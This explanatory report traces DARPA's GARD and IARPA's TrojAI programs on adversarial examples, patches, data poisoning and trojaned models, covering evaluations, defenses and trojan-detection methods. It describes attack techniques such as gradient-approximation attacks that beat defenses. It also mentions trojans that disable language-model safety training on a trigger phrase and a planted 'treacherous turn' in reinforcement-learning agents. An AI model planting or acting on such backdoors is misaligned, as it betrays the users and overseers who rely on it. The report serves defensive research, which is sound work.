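# How DARPA's and IARPA's image-era AI robustness programs ended, and what US funders paid for next

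## What were GARD and TrojAI meant to protect against?

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) and Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) were US government research programs on machine learning security that both started with images. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, opened GARD to proposals in February 2019. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which does similar work for US intelligence agencies, followed with TrojAI in May. GARD dealt mainly with inputs that make a working model give wrong answers, while TrojAI dealt with models that someone has sabotaged before the user gets them.

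The typical target in 2019 was an image classifier, a program that takes in the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label such as "stop sign" with a confidence score. Engineers train it on labeled examples rather than writing its rules by hand. A training algorithm adjusts its parameters (also called weights, often millions of them) until it produces the right labels. An attacker can therefore tamper with the training or with the pictures that the finished model receives.

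### Attacks on models that classify pictures

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. The alteration can be noise too faint for a person to notice, or a physical change to an object. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The road-sign classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving vehicle.

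The altered stop sign became the field's stock example. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the press release for GARD, a self-driving car's software mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit, and the agency warned that in a real attack the car would accelerate through. The experiment tested only a classifier, which names a sign, whereas a car also needs a detector to find the sign in the street scene. Lu and colleagues tried the stickered signs on detectors and reported the result in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). "Currently" was a sensible hedge, but DARPA (2025) was still telling prospective contractors that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings.

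An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, printed or displayed on a screen, that an attacker places in a scene so that a vision model misreads or misses an object. Tom Brown and colleagues at Google gave the standard demonstration in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). A classifier labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labeled it "toaster" with 99% confidence after a printed sticker was placed beside the banana. Software makes such a sticker by pasting a trial pattern into many pictures at random positions, sizes and angles, and repeatedly adjusting the pattern to raise the average probability of "toaster". The finished patch therefore works in scenes the attacker has never seen, and anyone can download the file and print it. *DPatch* (2018) extended the method to object detectors.

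Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data to make the resulting model misbehave. If the attacker adds enough stop-sign photographs labeled "speed limit" to a training set, the model will confuse the two signs for everyone who uses it. Crude mislabeling is easy to spot, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI's final report, describes a subtler attack called Poison Frogs, in which no single training picture looks suspicious.

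A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior that someone deliberately puts into a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the first ones, in classifiers for handwritten digits and U.S. street signs. They were worried about the risk to customers who hire a cloud company to train a model or download one trained by a stranger. A trojaned model can score as well as a clean one on all the customer's own tests.

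The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the call for proposals, describes an attack triggered by a yellow sticky note. An attacker adds perhaps a handful of pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labeled as a speed limit sign. A car using the resulting classifier stops at ordinary stop signs but drives through one with a sticky note on it. The trigger has to be rare, or routine testing would set it off, and it helps if the attacker controls when it appears. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives a more military example, in which a model tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues and a trojan makes it classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

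Trojans and adversarial examples are easier to distinguish by definition than in an actual model. The U.S. Army Research Office acknowledged that some adversarial examples produce the same errors as a trojan, even though nobody planted the weakness. It expected these to show up as false alarms, but hoped planted errors would be more precise than natural ones, so that software could tell them apart.

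### Why pictures came first

Part of the answer is mathematical. During training, software computes a number called the loss, which is large when the model's output is far from the correct label. It then works out how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower that loss. This set of slopes is the gradient. The same calculation runs back one step further, to the pixels. An attacker who holds a copy of the model can leave the parameters alone and compute which way to nudge every pixel so that the loss grows. The fast gradient sign method, an early technique of this kind, does it in one step:

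x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, L the loss, and ε the amount by which each pixel value moves up or down. If ε is small, x′ looks just like x to a person, but the model may still label it differently.

This procedure suits images because a pixel can be made very slightly brighter, whereas one word can't be changed gradually into another. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Reese and colleagues note that attackers had to adapt methods from computer vision to these discrete units.

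The focus on images also reflected the state of the research. In its 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA noted that most work on adversarial attacks had dealt with still images. The literature on audio was a fraction of the size and contained no physical attacks. Most of the known attacks that could be used to test defenses were therefore attacks on images.

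### How a DARPA or IARPA program begins and ends

DARPA has no laboratories. It spends most of its money on contracts with companies and universities, which it calls performers. A program starts when a program manager, usually a scientist or engineer on a term of three to five years, frames a problem and persuades the agency's leadership to fund work on it. The agency then publishes a request for proposals, called a broad agency announcement. One former manager recalls in *The DARPA Model* that the agency received five to ten times as many proposals as it could fund.

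The winning teams work toward milestones that the program manager sets in advance, and a separate group checks the results. For GARD, DARPA barred any organization with a contract to develop defenses from also building the testbed. At IARPA, testing takes about a quarter of a program's budget, or around $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified program, according to figures from its then director Jason Matheny in Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*. Teams normally compete, but TrojAI's founding plan had all the winning teams share code and hold weekly calls as a single group. The program later ran competitive rounds with a public leaderboard.

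A DARPA program usually ends after three to five years, just long enough to find out whether an idea is feasible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). A manager can cut a failing project sooner. On its archive of old programs, DARPA explained that it "shifts its resources to other priorities" when one concludes. IARPA "does not institutionalize programs", according to *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity*, published by its parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The agencies hope for a transition, in which an organization with an operational job takes over the results.

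A program's funding normally ends, so its end does not by itself show whether the work succeeded. Missed targets do not show this conclusively either. A speaker on *Disbelief to Doubt*, an episode of IARPA's podcast, said that many technologies find users in the intelligence agencies without having met their program's final metrics, because they still beat what the agencies have. Better evidence is what the performers achieved, who adopted it, and whether the agency paid for a successor. Some observers of DARPA credit its success partly to its habit of backing one line of technology through several generations of programs.

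### The two announcements of 2019

DARPA published its call for GARD on February 12. The Army Research Office, in partnership with IARPA, issued its call for TrojAI on May 2.

| | GARD | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Altered inputs, digital or physical, and data poisoning | Trojans in finished models |
| Goal | Defenses that work against broad classes of attack | Software that inspects a model and estimates the probability that it contains a trojan |
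| Technical areas | Theory; defense algorithms; a testbed for evaluation | One shared task, detection, in stages of rising difficulty |
| Type of data | Still images for every defense team, plus audio or video | Small images first, with audio and text as possible later stages |
| Planned length | 48 months, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 | 24 months: a base year and an option year |

GARD grew out of frustration with an arms race in which researchers would publish a defense against a particular attack and others would soon publish a way around it. The most promising defense then was adversarial training, in which engineers add pictures altered by an attack to the training set. It was slow, and it protected only against the kind of alteration the engineers had chosen beforehand. Hava Siegelmann, GARD's first program manager, wanted something closer to an immune system, with a broad response that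 improves after each attack. She said the field had "rushed ahead" with little attention to the weaknesses of its own products.

DARPA measured progress toward that goal mainly by how much of the accuracy lost under attack a new defense recovered. It calculated this share as (M − P) / (N − P), where N is a model's accuracy without an attack, P is its accuracy under attack with no defense, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%. A defense that restores it to 34% scores 0.3, the threshold for the first phase. The threshold for the last phase was 0.95, which in this example means restoring accuracy to 86%.

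A companion score divided the new defense's gain by an existing defense's gain. By the last phase, DARPA wanted a ratio above 3 for images and above 100 for sound and video. A ratio of 100 is possible only if the existing defense recovers one percent or less of the performance lost to the attack, which suggests DARPA thought audio and video models had very little protection.

TrojAI was smaller and narrower than GARD. IARPA expected to support eight to ten senior researchers at a fifth of their time, along with 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year. It chose to inspect finished models because it considered the alternatives unworkable: modern training sets were too large to clean, and many users adapted models they had found online, a practice called transfer learning, which a trojan can survive. The target for each stage was to close half the gap between random guessing and perfect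 detection, far less than the near-total recovery DARPA wanted from GARD.

DARPA described GARD as basic research and excluded military systems and datasets from it. Neither agency paid its teams to invent attacks. GARD's teams had to work from published attacks, and TrojAI's could expect new types of trojan only after someone outside the program had described them. GARD also excluded privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data from a finished model. IARPA planned a separate program for those, Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS), to run from November 2019 to December 2021, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* (2018).

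### Language models arrive

TrojAI began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to cover more types of AI and to remove trojans as well as detect them. Because of the extension, the program was still running when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. TrojAI's detectors needed access to the model itself, but outsiders could only send ChatGPT questions, not examine its weights. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights researchers could obtain. Reese and colleagues credit that release with making it possible for the program to study large language models.

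Attackers gained options as the range of model outputs grew. The classifiers in TrojAI's first planned stage had five possible answers, so a trojan could at worst make them give a wrong one. A chatbot can write almost anything, and researchers went on to build trojans that switch off a language model's safety training when a certain phrase appears, or that make it write code with security holes. Under its original schedule, GARD was by then in its last phase. DARPA's 2019 announcement had listed text, along with infrared and lidar, as an optional extra for defense teams.

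## What did GARD produce, and how did it close?

GARD produced open-source software for testing defenses, a public set of photographed attacks, and at least one defense that far outperformed older methods. It did not produce a defense that stops every attack. Bruce Draper, who managed the program from the start of the work, didn't think anyone could. "That sort of silver bullet has never happened in cyber defense," he said in *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 podcast episode from the Open Source Initiative.

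### The teams and the theory

Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over when his predecessor left DARPA unexpectedly. He managed about 15 organizations. Universities developed most of the algorithms, while IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies did most of the testing.

Intel and Georgia Tech jointly led one of the teams, in what Intel (2020) described as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. They wanted to improve object detection by checking whether a scene is coherent in space, time and meaning. For example, if a system detects a stop sign in only one frame of a video, or in the middle of a lake, the detection is probably wrong.

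DARPA asked GARD's theorists what makes a model vulnerable, how to measure the weakness, and when a defense is possible. It hoped for defenses with performance bounds, which state how well a defense will do against an attacker with given resources. In 2023 Draper said the practice was still ahead of the theory. Cryptographers can say how much security a key of a given length provides, and he wanted something similar for AI, but nobody had it yet.

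### One evaluation from start to finish

Armory was GARD's testbed. An engineer describes a test in a configuration file, and Armory runs it in a container, a self-contained software package that works the same way on different computers. This lets other teams repeat the test. Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that IBM started before GARD and that the program expanded.

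*Scenarios*, part of the documentation for the Armory testbed, includes a scenario that uses satellite images. The model is Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that proposes boxes where an object might be and then labels each box. It was trained first on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and then on xView, a public set of overhead images with 62 types of object.

The defense is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in an image and may remove some of the attacker's pattern with it. It was a baseline that the performers were supposed to beat.

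The attackers want to stop the detector from finding objects. They can prepare in advance and may adapt their attack to the defense, but they can alter the image only inside a patch of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The images are 300 to 500 pixels on a side, so the largest patch covers 4% to 11% of the image.

Armory then runs the attack, in this case masked projected gradient descent. This method works like the fast gradient sign method, but it changes only the pixels inside the patch and takes many small steps instead of one. After each step, it recalculates which way to change each of those pixels.

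The final step is to score the detector, usually by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. It rises as the detector finds more of the real objects and falls as it reports objects that aren't there. On clean pictures, the detector scored 0.284 undefended and 0.232 with JPEG compression as a defense. The largest patch cut those scores to 0.076 and 0.092.

DARPA's recovery formula gives (0.092 − 0.076) / (0.284 − 0.076), or about 0.08, compared with a target of 0.3 for GARD's first phase. JPEG compression lowered the detector's score on clean pictures by more than it raised the score under attack. The test used only 100 pictures, so even that gain may be noise.

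Baselines for video and sound were no better. A model that names the action in a video clip was right 92% of the time, but its accuracy fell to zero when an attack altered a patch covering 15% of the frame. Compressing the video did not restore any of that accuracy. In one speech recognition test, MP3 compression made the transcripts of attacked recordings worse. These results also show a flaw in DARPA's companion score, which is a ratio to an existing defense's gain and is therefore meaningless when that defense gains nothing.

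Armory also covered data poisoning. In a traffic sign scenario, the attacker adds a trigger to 1–30% of the training pictures of one sign and labels them as another. In a subtler version, the attacker makes imperceptible changes to pictures of the target sign and adds the trigger to them, but leaves every label correct.

A defender can try to filter out the poisoned pictures, but a crude filter may remove anything unusual. Armory therefore also measured whether a filter removed clean pictures from only a few types of sign, which would make the model worse at recognizing those types.

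### Attacks designed for the defense

JPEG compression looks like a much better defense when the attacker doesn't know about it. In *Segment and Complete* (2021), which GARD funded, Liu, Levine and colleagues measured the difference by attacking a detector with 100-by-100 patches. They first ignored the defense, then designed the patch to beat it, which is called an adaptive attack.

The table gives their mAP scores on COCO, multiplied by 100. The last two columns show the results of applying DARPA's recovery formula to these scores.

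| Defense | Clean pictures | Attack ignores defense | Adaptive attack | Recovery, attack ignores defense | Recovery, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

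JPEG compression repairs two-thirds of the damage in the easier test but only a tenth against an attacker who knows how the defense works, so a team that ran only the easier test would overstate the benefit of compression.

The easier attack does badly because its patch is tuned to uncompressed pictures, and compression damages the pattern. Tuning the patch to compressed pictures is harder because JPEG compression rounds numbers off, and a rounded number usually doesn't change when the original changes slightly. The gradient through that step is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker's software can't use it to improve the patch. The attacker can get around this by running the detector with compression but calculating the gradient as if compression did nothing. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but it is accurate enough to defeat the defense.

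Armory's early baselines included the easier kind of test. In a satellite scene scenario from June 2020, an attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 93% to 6%, and JPEG compression brought it back to 40%. But the attack images were made using the undefended model. The documentation disclosed this and promised adaptive attacks for the performers' defenses. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* later left the defended scores blank for a version of JPEG compression that engineers couldn't calculate gradients through. That was the right decision, because a weaker attack would have made the defense look stronger than it was.

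Google Research built a self-study repository to teach researchers to spot this kind of mistake. It contained what DARPA (2021) called "test dummies", defenses that were built on popular ideas but that experts already knew to be broken. Researchers could practice finding the faults in them, then look for the same faults in their own work. A high score may just mean that nobody has attacked a defense properly. According to DARPA, people in the field often believed that a defense would work across a range of attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it.

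### How Segment and Complete works

Segment and Complete finds the patch, blacks it out and passes the rest of the picture to an ordinary detector, which needs no retraining. Removing the patch also helps the detector find objects elsewhere in the scene, because detectors use context and a small patch can disrupt detection in distant parts of the picture.

The first component is a segmenter, a neural network that estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. Liu and colleagues first trained it on 55,000 attacked pictures. An attacker can design a patch to fool the segmenter as well as the detector, so they then trained the segmenter a second time on patches designed to fool it.

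The second component, shape completion, corrects the segmenter's remaining errors. If the patch is assumed to be a square with sides of s pixels, the software compares a square of that size, at every possible position, with the pixels that the segmenter flagged. Wherever the two differ by no more than a fraction γ of the square's area, the software blacks out the whole square. It repeats this for several sizes because s isn't known in advance.

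This procedure provably blacks out the entire patch if the segmenter gets no more than γ × s² pixels wrong. With a 100-by-100-pixel patch and γ set to 0.1, for example, the segmenter could get 1,000 pixels wrong without exposing any of the patch. A larger γ tolerates more errors but may hide more of the scene. The software starts with a low γ and raises it only if it finds nothing.

The proof doesn't cover how often the segmenter stays within that limit, and an attacker will try to push it over, so this had to be tested by experiment. Under adaptive attack, the segmenter with only its first round of training raised the detector's COCO score from 14.4 to 18.7. Most of the protection came from the second round, which trained the segmenter against attacks on itself and raised the score to 40.5. Shape completion, the part with the proof, added 3.5 points, bringing the score to 44.0.

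The recovery score of 0.86 on COCO beat DARPA's target of 0.7 for the second phase, when the paper appeared, but missed the final phase's target of 0.95. On xView, where the team used the detector that came with Armory, the score for the largest patch was 0.77. Segment and Complete did better on DARPA's other measure. Its gain on COCO was about seven times that of adversarial training, above the final target of three times for images. These results come from the inventors' own tests, which used the strongest attack they had managed to devise, and not from an official GARD evaluation.

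### Photographs of printed patches

All of those patches were purely digital. To test printed patches in real places, researchers at MITRE made APRICOT, short for Adversarial Patches Rearranged In Context (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019). They designed 60 patches to make detectors report objects that weren't there, such as an apple, a cat or a suitcase. They aimed 20 patches at each of three detectors and printed them about ten inches across. In the summer of 2019, before GARD's planned start that December, 20 volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in public places. They took 1,011 pictures, indoors and outdoors, from whatever distances and angles they liked.

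The patches worked much less well in photographs than when the team pasted them into pictures digitally. Those aimed at Faster R-CNN made it report the intended object in 50% of the digital pictures but only 17% of the photographs. For the other two detectors, the rate fell from 23% to 6% and from 39% to 3%. The Faster R-CNN patches caused a false detection, intended or not, in 43% of the photographs.

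Patch size also contributed to the drop, along with printing and lighting. The pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture, whereas a photographed patch typically filled about 2%. Among the Faster R-CNN patches that filled less than a tenth of the picture, the printed ones did better than the pasted ones, at 15% against 7%. An attacker who can hang up a large poster may therefore do better than the headline figures suggest.

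Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector to find the patches, with an average precision of 0.94 out of 1. A second detector, trained on squares and circles of random noise, did almost as well. Evidently the detectors had learned to spot loud colors and busy textures rather than anything specific to an attack. The team warned that an attacker could evade such detectors by making the patches look more natural.

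Segment and Complete reduced the success rate on part of this collection from 7.97% to 2.17%. That part had only 138 photographs, so the drop was from 11 successes to 3.

The patches in APRICOT's photographs are fixed, so an attacker can't adapt them to a new defense. Armory's developers addressed this with a second collection, Dynamic APRICOT, which has green screens where the patches would be. Software can insert a new patch for each test and match it to the recorded lighting. One attack caused the detector to report the attacker's chosen object 99% of the time, with or without JPEG compression.

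They used the same trick in computer-generated street scenes, where they also tried giving the detector a depth sensor. When the attacker could alter only the camera's picture, a medium-sized patch cut the camera-only detector's score from 0.48 to 0.24, but cut the score of the detector with depth data only from 0.58 to 0.56. In a later version, the attacker could also shift the depth readings by up to three meters, and a patch lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.50. The sample sizes were only 10 and 20 pictures, but a second sensor seems to help mainly when the attacker can't tamper with it.

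### The release and the handover

DARPA published Armory, the expanded ART, APRICOT and Google's practice material in December 2021, halfway through the program. Draper wanted AI security to work like cryptography, where researchers publish their methods and invite everyone to break them. He also thought protecting only military systems would be pointless if an enemy could paralyze a city by making its self-driving cars crash. In January 2022 he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a related program would offer the armed forces something more specific (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*).

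GARD ended roughly on schedule. It was planned to run for 48 months from December 2019, which put its end in late 2023, early in fiscal 2024. That was the last fiscal year for which the Pentagon requested money for the program ($10 million). Draper expected IBM to continue with ART and Two Six to continue with Armory. Armory's developers planned to archive the GARD version in 2024 and move to a successor.

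At an online event in March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said GARD had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. As an example of the threat, he mentioned a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. He said some of the tools had gone to the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, which could adapt them for military needs and pass them on to the rest of the department.

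Turek called the CDAO a natural partner, and the choice made sense because the office exists to spread AI through the department. But in the remarks DefenseScoop quoted, he didn't name any military system that used the tools. Giving software to a central office is an early step in a transition, and whether it protects anything depends on who then adopts it.

### Did the defenses deserve the name?

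"State-of-the-art" is a much weaker claim than "guaranteeing", and it soon goes out of date in a field moving this fast. In 2025, Zheng, Sun and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, ran 11 patch defenses through the same tests, using 11 detectors and 94 types of patch meant to hide people. Under attack, the detectors had an average precision of 31 out of 100 with no defense and 61 with Segment and Complete. Three newer defenses, all published in 2024, reached about 76.

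Segment and Complete was still the fastest of the nine defenses in that comparison, at 44 milliseconds per picture. PAD, one of the three leaders, took about half a minute, which is too slow for a moving car.

The results of adaptive tests were worse. Zheng and colleagues found Segment and Complete "easily bypassed", although its developers had reported almost no loss under adaptive attack. The two teams used different patches and detectors, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But they show why an adaptive test can never settle whether a defense is robust, since it measures the defense only against the best attack anyone has thought of so far.

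PAD held up well, partly because it relies on a large, complicated model that makes gradients hard for attackers to use. JPEG compression has a similar effect. PAD may be truly robust, or it may only seem so because nobody has found a workaround yet.

Some of the weakness came from the training data. Segment and Complete failed against patches that resemble natural images, as the APRICOT team had feared for detectors of this kind. Against another type of patch, which hides people from object detectors, it left the average precision at 4. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on a wider variety of patches, the figure rose to 71, even though the new training set didn't include that type. This suggests that GARD's basic idea was sound but needed far more training examples than its inventors had given it.

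The threat may also be smaller than most tests suggest. Hingun (2023), in *REAP*, tried existing patch attacks on a more realistic benchmark, and they failed on most of the pictures. Adversarial training stopped nearly all the remaining attacks, with only a minor loss of performance on clean data. The same general method had recovered just 12% of the damage in the COCO tests, but in those the attacker could tailor each patch to a single picture. Scores on synthetic data were a poor guide to scores on the realistic benchmark, which is a reason for caution about results from Armory's computer-generated streets.

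Certified defenses come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. The limits are strict and usually specify the size and number of patches in advance. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defenses under conditions that favored the defenses. With one patch, the better of the two gave a common detector an average precision of 69, compared with 87 for the best uncertified defense. The computation required by the better certified defense also grew exponentially with the number of patches.

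## How did TrojAI test for trojans before language models?

TrojAI's teams had to judge whether a model contained a trojan without knowing how it was trained. This put them in the position of the kind of buyer that Gu and colleagues had worried about in 2017, who gets a finished model from an outside company or a stranger. The buyer can examine the weights and run the model on a few clean examples, but doesn't know what a trigger would look like or what a trojan would do. An attacker can take a popular model from a public library such as Hugging Face, train a trojan into it and upload the result under a similar name.

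The program left out trojans hidden in a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. Reese and colleagues reasoned that a buyer could find these by comparing the design with published ones. Weights are much harder to check because nobody knows what each of several million numbers should be.

### One round from start to finish

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory for measurement and standards, ran the tests. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described two tasks, building reference sets of models and running a contest on models the contestants never saw.

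NIST trained 1,200 image classifiers for Round 1, in June 2020. The early rounds used artificial pictures, each with a traffic sign pasted onto a street scene. To make a trojaned model, NIST added a trigger such as a small red polygon to some of the training pictures and changed their labels. Many trojans worked only on one type of sign. For those, NIST also put the polygon on other signs and left their labels correct, so that the model would learn to react to the polygon only on the targeted type.

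NIST kept only accurate models, because a badly trained model makes mistakes that look as if a trojan caused them. Over the whole program, it set aside 28,235 models that were either not accurate enough or surplus.

NIST released 1,000 of the Round 1 models, with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept 100 for the test and another 100, the holdout set, for a final check.

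Each team wrote a program that took in a model and returned the probability that the model contained a trojan. The team uploaded the program to Google Drive in a container. A NIST server checked for new uploads about every ten minutes. It copied each one to a virtual machine with no internet connection, ran it on hidden test models and posted the score on a public leaderboard.

NIST kept the hidden models because researchers might otherwise have solved the hard cases by hand, and the program's goal was detectors that worked without human help. Sending the models to the teams would have saved them a lot of software engineering.

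Because teams could submit about every 12 hours, a team could gradually tune its detector to the test models without ever seeing them, by keeping every change that raised its score. The holdout set was meant to catch this.

According to the announcement *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, NIST ran the holdout models through every container that had met the round's target. The main score was cross-entropy (lower is better), and the target was about 0.345. IceTorch scored 0.22 and Perspecta scored 0.28. Two other teams missed the target this time, with 0.40 and 0.41, but with only 100 models, that could have been bad luck. The organizers concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set.

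### Why the main score changed

Cross-entropy penalizes a detector for giving low probability to the right answer. If p is the stated probability of a trojan, the penalty is −ln(p) for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. A detector that always answers 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. Half of that, 0.345, is in line with IARPA's original goal of closing half the gap between guessing and a perfect score of 0.

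But the penalty grows without limit as a wrong answer becomes more confident. Suppose a detector examines five trojaned and five clean models. It gets nine right with 99% confidence, but gives one clean model a 99.9% chance of being trojaned. The table shows the effect of moving every score closer to 50% without changing the order.

| | Confidence in the nine right answers | Confidence in the wrong answer | Average cross-entropy | ROC-AUC |
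|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.700 | 0.80 |
| Scores pulled toward the middle | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.335 | 0.80 |

The original detector does worse than guessing and the adjusted one meets the target, although both classify all ten models the same way. The adjustment doesn't change ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the models are ranked. ROC-AUC is the share of pairs of one trojaned and one clean model in which the trojaned model gets the higher score. In five of the 25 pairs here, the clean model that was wrongly flagged as trojaned gets the higher score instead.

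Teams soon learned to make such adjustments. In a round on malware detectors, one submission output only two values, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the round's lowest cross-entropy, 0.147. The submission with the best ROC-AUC, 0.992, had a cross-entropy of 0.244. In another round, a team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over its last 14 or so submissions, while its ROC-AUC barely moved. The team had spent that effort on the scoring rule, and the program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure.

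ROC-AUC doesn't determine how high a score must be before a buyer rejects a model, though. The right threshold depends on how common trojans are. About half of TrojAI's models had one. If only one in 1,000 of the models a buyer checked had a trojan, a detector that was right 90% of the time on both clean and trojaned models would flag more than 100 clean models for every trojaned one it caught.

### From street signs to malware

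Over the program, the test and evaluation team built 19,264 models for its rounds, about half of them trojaned. Image classifiers and conventional text models each made up a little over a third. Large language models, which the team added in 2024, made up 1%.

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists four image classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, before the program turned to text. The text models did narrower jobs than a chatbot, such as judging whether a review was positive, picking out names or finding the answer to a question in a passage. Their triggers were characters, words or phrases. The first text round did not work as intended, because teams solved it immediately and some supposedly clean models turned out to be trojaned.

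TrojAI added object detection in 2022. A trojan can make a detector add, move or delete the box around an object, as well as mislabel it. In one example, a patch on a zebra made the detector miss that zebra but still find the rest of the herd.

TrojAI next tested malware detectors, starting with small networks that classified PDF files as harmless or malicious from 135 numbers, such as the page count and the number of pieces of JavaScript. To plant a trojan, the team set 3 to 30 of those numbers to chosen values in some of the harmless training files and left the labels correct. The model learned to treat that combination of values as a sign that a file was safe, so an attacker could get a malicious file classified as harmless by giving it the same values. Later rounds covered Android apps and network traffic.

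The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) worked on trojans in reinforcement learning, in which software called an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In one game, the agent had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping in lava. The researchers reversed the rewards whenever five lava squares formed a cross in the agent's view. The trained agent normally walked to the goal, but walked into the lava after seeing a cross. This trigger could occur in the game itself, so an attacker wouldn't have to tamper with the agent's sensors.

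The researchers also tried to produce a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well until people can no longer stop it. They set up rewards that favored such a turn, but no agent developed one on its own. They could, however, easily plant similar behavior by data poisoning.

### Looking for a trojan in the weights

Weight analysis looks for the changes a trojan makes to a model's weights. For example, a trojan might make a model label any picture containing a trigger as a "speed limit" sign. The model then gives that label to a far wider range of pictures, so in many networks the last-layer weights leading to it add up to an unusually large total. A simple statistical test for outliers can detect this.

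Most trojans are harder to detect, so most teams trained a second model to recognize them. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes one of the simplest versions, which requires no information about the trigger or the suspect model's outputs.

The software starts with models known to be clean or trojaned. It puts each model's weights in a single list, in the same order, and subtracts the weights of a reference model. If all the models began as copies of the same public model, this leaves only the changes from later training. The software then rescales each block of weights so that no block dominates. It keeps the 25 blocks that best separate clean models from trojaned ones and, within those blocks, the 1,000 most informative weights.

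Finally, it fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each of those weights by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. Checking a new model then takes only some arithmetic. A related detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), which used summary statistics of the weights, processed all the models in the PDF round in about ten minutes.

The standard form of the linear method had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the September 2022 image classification round, 0.97 in a question-answering round and 1.00 in the first lava game. It did much worse when the models had not started from the same weights. Training usually begins with random weights, and the units in a layer can end up in any order without affecting what the model does, so weight number 5,000 in one model may be unrelated to weight number 5,000 in another.

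On models trained from scratch for a separate public contest, the method scored 0.54 for handwritten digits and 0.44 for traffic signs, no better than guessing. Sorting the weights in each block by size raised those scores to 0.87 and 0.90, because a sorted list is the same whatever order the units are in. But sorting also discards where each weight came from, and on one set of TrojAI models it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80.

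Spare capacity also makes trojans harder to detect, because in a model much larger than its task requires, a trojan can spread across many weights and change each one very little. NIST designed its February 2023 object detection round around this difficulty. Majurski (2023) told the teams in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard* that the round's models had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO. The linear method's score fell from 0.96 in the previous object detection round to 0.52.

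The new round also mixed several datasets and architectures, which makes any classifier trained on other models less reliable, so spare capacity may not be the whole explanation. The biggest practical weakness of weight analysis may be that it needs a collection of clean and trojaned models similar to the suspect one. NIST supplied that collection in every round, but a buyer with a single model from an unfamiliar company would have to build it.

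### Working backward to the trigger

Trigger inversion looks for an input pattern that would set off a trojan. For an image classifier, the software takes some clean pictures of, say, stop signs and picks a wrong label t. It then searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which controls where the pattern covers the picture, that minimize

L(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|, where x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is a clean picture, x′ is the same picture with the pattern added, and f is the model. The loss L is small when the model gives x′ the label t. The second term grows with the size of the mask, and λ sets the term's weight. The software uses gradients to adjust p and m over many small steps, much as an attacker makes an adversarial patch.

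Making a clean model classify stop signs as speed limit signs should take a large pattern. A small pattern is enough in a trojaned model, because the trojan creates a shortcut between the two labels. If the search finds a small pattern that works, the model is probably trojaned. The search also gives the buyer a suspected trigger to examine, while weight analysis gives only a probability that the model is trojaned.

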